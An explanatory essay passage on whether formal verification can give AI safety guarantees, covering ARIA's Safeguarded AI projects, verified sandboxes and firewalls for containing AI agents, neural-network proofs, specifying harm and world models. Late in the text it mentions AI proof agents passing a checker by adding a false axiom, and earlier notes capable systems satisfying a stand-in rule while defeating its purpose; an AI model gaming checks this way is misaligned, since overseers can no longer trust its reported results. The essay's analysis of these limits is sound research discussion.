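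In December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also lists 22 theory projects, which are developing languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One of the earlier application teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA has not yet reported a deployed AI system with the kind of guarantee the original plan described.

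Both the change of plan and the choice of cybersecurity bring the programme closer to what worked for HACL*.

### What cryptography had

Verified cryptographic code had a published standard to follow, and most routines were short. Maintainers could replace one routine at a time. Researchers had also stated what an attacker could do, such as see every branch taken and every memory address accessed. The table compares these conditions with those for three things people might want to prove about AI.

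| What to prove | Agreed specification? | Small code? | Can users replace one part at a time? | Stated attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve25519 code is correct and has no timing leaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software around an AI model is secure | Often | Sometimes | Often | Usually |
| A network's outputs have a narrow property | For some tasks | Short program, but up to billions of weights | Usually only the whole network | For some properties |
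| An AI system will not cause harm | No | No, and the proof must also cover its surroundings | Rarely | No |

### Software around a model

The software around a model includes its login system, the sandbox that limits which files it can reach, and the firewall between it and the internet. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. That is much easier than specifying harmlessness, but a system that meets this specification could still let in someone with a stolen password.

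In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over their own wires but now often use the internet. A firewall has a limited job, and an operator can install one without rebuilding the systems it protects.

Precedents also exist outside cryptography. From 2012 to 2017, HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, built verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. But such verification has been laborious. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) puts the verification of the operating-system core seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or one or two lines per working day.

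AI has reduced the work of verifying ordinary software too. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf models tried to write verified code for more than 12,000 specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but on only 44% and 27% in the other two. In 2026 the team behind the proof assistant Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This theorem is useful but incomplete, because a program that did not compress anything would also satisfy it.

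ARIA now asks for software components with proofs "under clearly stated threat models". Its May 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, acknowledges that attackers may find routes the proofs do not cover, so systems will also need other defences.

Even perfect software of this kind controls only what an AI agent can reach. If the agent has permission to send email, a flawless firewall will let through both fraudulent and honest messages.

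### What has anyone proved about neural networks?

A neural network is a long formula. In a common design, each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. To verify a property, a tool has to show that the network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some range.

The simplest way to bound a neural network's outputs is the range tracking that Fiat-Crypto uses for integers, which ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but range tracking uses only the two ranges, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. Fiat-Crypto's developers could work around such problems by rewriting a formula by hand, but a large network has far too many for that, and the ranges get looser with every layer.

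A more precise method considers separately the cases where a neuron's sum is positive and where it is not. With 300 neurons there are up to 2^300 combinations, so the tool has to rule out most of them without examining each one. In 2017, the year of Firefox 57, Guy Katz and colleagues used a method like this on prototype networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 such neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Among other properties, they examined whether the network ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Like verified cryptographic code, the network is small and experts can agree on the rule it should follow.

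Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can write down what most of those weights do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use an understanding of a network's inner workings to shorten proofs about its performance. They studied very small, single-layer networks, similar in design to language models, that find the largest number in a list. Jason Gross, the first author, had also worked on Fiat-Crypto.

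There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves exactly how accurate the network is. But there are about 280 trillion possible lists of eight numbers, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's attention mechanism gives the most weight to the largest number and a separate part copies that number to the output. In a simplified version, one checks, for each combination of three numbers, how much more attention the larger of the first two gets than the smaller when the third is at the end of the list. That takes 64^3, or about 262,000, checks. The results limit how much attention the other numbers can get, and one then calculates whether the copying still works at that limit.

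The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, which may be lower than the network's true accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a correct explanation of how the network works gives a higher minimum with less computation. The method can therefore test explanations, because a false or vague one produces a weak guarantee or a long proof.

Gross and colleagues also found a major obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. The weights of a trained network contain many small deviations from the neat algorithm, with no pattern that a proof could use. If 100 such errors have size 1 and random signs, they typically add up to about 10. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 100. Each further layer can make this worse. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. This might work for larger networks,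 but the estimates would not cover the worst case, which is the main advantage of a proof, especially against an attacker who looks for that case.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, for one safety module of a robot. A verifier certifies part of the space of possible inputs, and a shield overrides the module everywhere else. With high probability, no more than a small share of the certified inputs is unsafe. The robot might encounter the unsafe inputs often, however, so the guarantee also depends on how common each input is in operation. If 0.1% of the certified inputs are unsafe, and no input is more than 50 times as common as it would be if all were equally likely, the robot could act unsafely in up to 5% of its steps.

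None of these results comes close to a guarantee about what text a large language model will produce. People wrote or generated the cryptographic code with its proof in mind, whereas training produces weights that nobody designed. Retraining a network changes its weights, so developers have to redo every proof about it.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that harm is easy to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on a huge number of facts about the person who follows it. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

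If a specification uses a stand-in for harm that is easier to measure and usually accompanies it, a capable system that searches for the best plan within the rule will tend to find plans that follow the rule but defeat its purpose. A specification may therefore have to be very accurate to be of any use.

A verified guarantee that an AI system will not cause harm would need a specification of harm, and there is no official standard to check that specification against. Cryptographers have had trouble with far easier specifications. The one for ML-KEM in libcrux contained a wrong constant for about 18 months, even though there was an official standard to compare it with and test cases to run.

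Defenders of these proposals recommend starting with narrow rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and chips that work only in permitted locations. A whole system can also be easier to specify than one of its parts. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

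Narrow rules avoid the problem of defining harm, but they protect against less. Suppose a DNA synthesizer rejects every sequence on a list. On average, about three different three-letter DNA codes specify the same amino acid, so a protein with 100 amino acids has around 3^100 possible DNA sequences, far too many to list. The machine could compare proteins instead, but then an attacker could try a slightly different protein that does the same damage. A specification that also covered those variants would have to say which proteins are dangerous.

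There are two better arguments for trying to write specifications. Outsiders can examine and criticize a written rule, which they cannot do with a network's weights. AI could also help people write the rules, for instance by finding situations where two proposed versions conflict.

Some critics argue that the limits are fundamental. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that when a system checks the meaning of its own outputs, even simple forms of the task are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But SMT solvers work on problems at least this hard every day, and solve many of those that arise in practice. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that strict definitions of safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible. Under their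 definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that sometimes declined a question that a person could answer would not count as generally intelligent, but it could still be very useful.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes an objection that applies even if people agree on a definition of harm. Programs follow complete rules that a prover can work with, but nothing close to a complete set exists for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, getting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verified AI have mostly dismissed them.

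Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that some proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, and an exact model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

The history of cryptographic code supports this objection. A processor is much easier to model than a human body, since people designed it and the manufacturer publishes a manual. Yet the models in these proofs leave out power consumption and speculative execution, and attackers have used both to steal secrets.

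Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can also list everything people might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check every possibility. Suppose a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. Two seconds later they must be within 6 metres of where they started, so a car that stays out of that circle for those two seconds will not hit them, whichever way they move.

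This works well if the list of possibilities is short. On a crowded street, the circles could cover the whole road and the car would never move. The problem is even harder for a chatbot, because almost any message could lead somebody to do something harmful. A verifier that accounted for every possible reaction would have to block nearly everything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't inspect. They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

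If people cannot write the model by hand, AI might learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simplified, symbolic version of what they learn, with a measured error, that a verifier can use. This is a research plan, not yet a finished system. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that good predictions alone do not make a learned model safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to dangerous decisions, and later updates can preserve them.

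### Do opaque weights and complexity rule out proofs?

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove a general AI safe, except for a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computing power. The paper also suggests that proving anything significant about extremely complex systems is probably impossible.

In the comments on Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that nobody has to verify every possible program, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. HACL*'s developers, for example, wrote it in a restricted language to make it easier to verify. Omohundro was answering a common objection from critics of verification, who cite the halting problem, the result that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Another commenter, who strongly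 supports proof-carrying code, still called the proposals that Dickson criticizes "wildly unrealistic".

People can also check a network's output without understanding the network, much as CryptOpt's checker verifies assembly without anyone having to trust the search that found it. Tegmark and Omohundro want to require a proof for each action a powerful AI recommends. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this approach to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well.

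Checking an AI system's output is a good answer to the problem of opaque weights if there are rules to check it against. CryptOpt's checker compares the assembly with an exact program, and chess has official rules. For an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, somebody would have to write the rules first.

In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety, and also raises the practical objection that developers who used it instead of generally capable AI would not be competitive. Performance mattered to the engineers who adopted verified cryptography, and it would be far harder to persuade people to adopt verified programs that were much less capable than ordinary AI.

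Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take less effort over time, because new AI systems could reuse the same specifications and proof methods. In Fiat-Crypto, for example, a user can often add a new prime by changing a few parameters. Reuse is likely to work for firewalls and sandboxes, which do not depend on a particular model's weights.

### Does the research pay off only if advanced AI is distant?

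Research on verified guarantees might seem pointless if they take decades to develop and advanced AI arrives in a few years. Current forecasts leave open whether it will arrive that soon. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to reach a more difficult milestone, matching the best experts in every field, by 2030.

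We cannot tell from the history of cryptography which forecast leaves enough time. A machine-checked proof for TLS 1.3 came 12 years after Halevi's call for proof-checking software. The same interval after Tegmark and Omohundro's paper would end in 2035, which is too late for Patel's forecast but early enough for the other one. But verified code reached Firefox only three years after the first verified Curve25519 code, and fifty years after the first general method for proving programs correct. These figures also come from a field where verification succeeded.

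A better reason to doubt the argument is that the AI progress that shortens the deadline also speeds up the proofs. AI provers will become very powerful in the next few years if Patel is right, and people will have longer to do the work themselves if the institute's panel is right. ARIA followed this logic in 2025 when it stopped paying for AI capabilities it expected to get for free and put the money into tools for using them.

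But faster proofs shorten only the time spent on proofs. Suppose a project would take ten years, with five spent on proofs and five on specifications, models and persuading people to use the result. If AI makes the proofs 50 times as fast, the project takes 5.1 years. If proofs account for only one of the ten years, the project still takes just over nine.

For cryptographic routines, the standards already existed, and most of the work went into tools and proofs. AI has therefore helped a lot, reducing the time for a whole algorithm in SymCrypt to about a week. The gain was smaller for TLS. AI agents took two weeks to write a client and server with proofs of correctness, but they did not produce the security proof that Project Everest had struggled with for years. Nearly all the difficulty in verifying a claim that an AI system is harmless is in the specification and the world model.

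AI may also help with specifications and assumptions. Ammann's programme is developing ways for people and AI to write specifications together, and for people to find hidden assumptions in them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. It is hard to say how much AI can speed up this work, because people have to understand and agree on a specification before it is useful.

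They also need to rely on the checker. An AI cannot prove a false theorem in a sound logic, but it can exploit a bug in the checker, or add a false axiom, as CryptoProver's agents did. This is why Ammann names proof checkers as a possible target for verification. Ammann also leaves open whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and says that how much they can contribute depends on this.

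The argument about timing is therefore weakest for software around a model. A verified firewall released in 2027 would be useful under either forecast, and it could be built without a theory of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend spreading research over methods that could be ready at different times, from ordinary testing to full proofs, because nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. The argument is still strong for a guarantee that a general AI system will do no harm. Making proofs easier to produce does not supply the missing specification or a reliable model of how people will respond, and nobody has shown that either could be ready by 2030.
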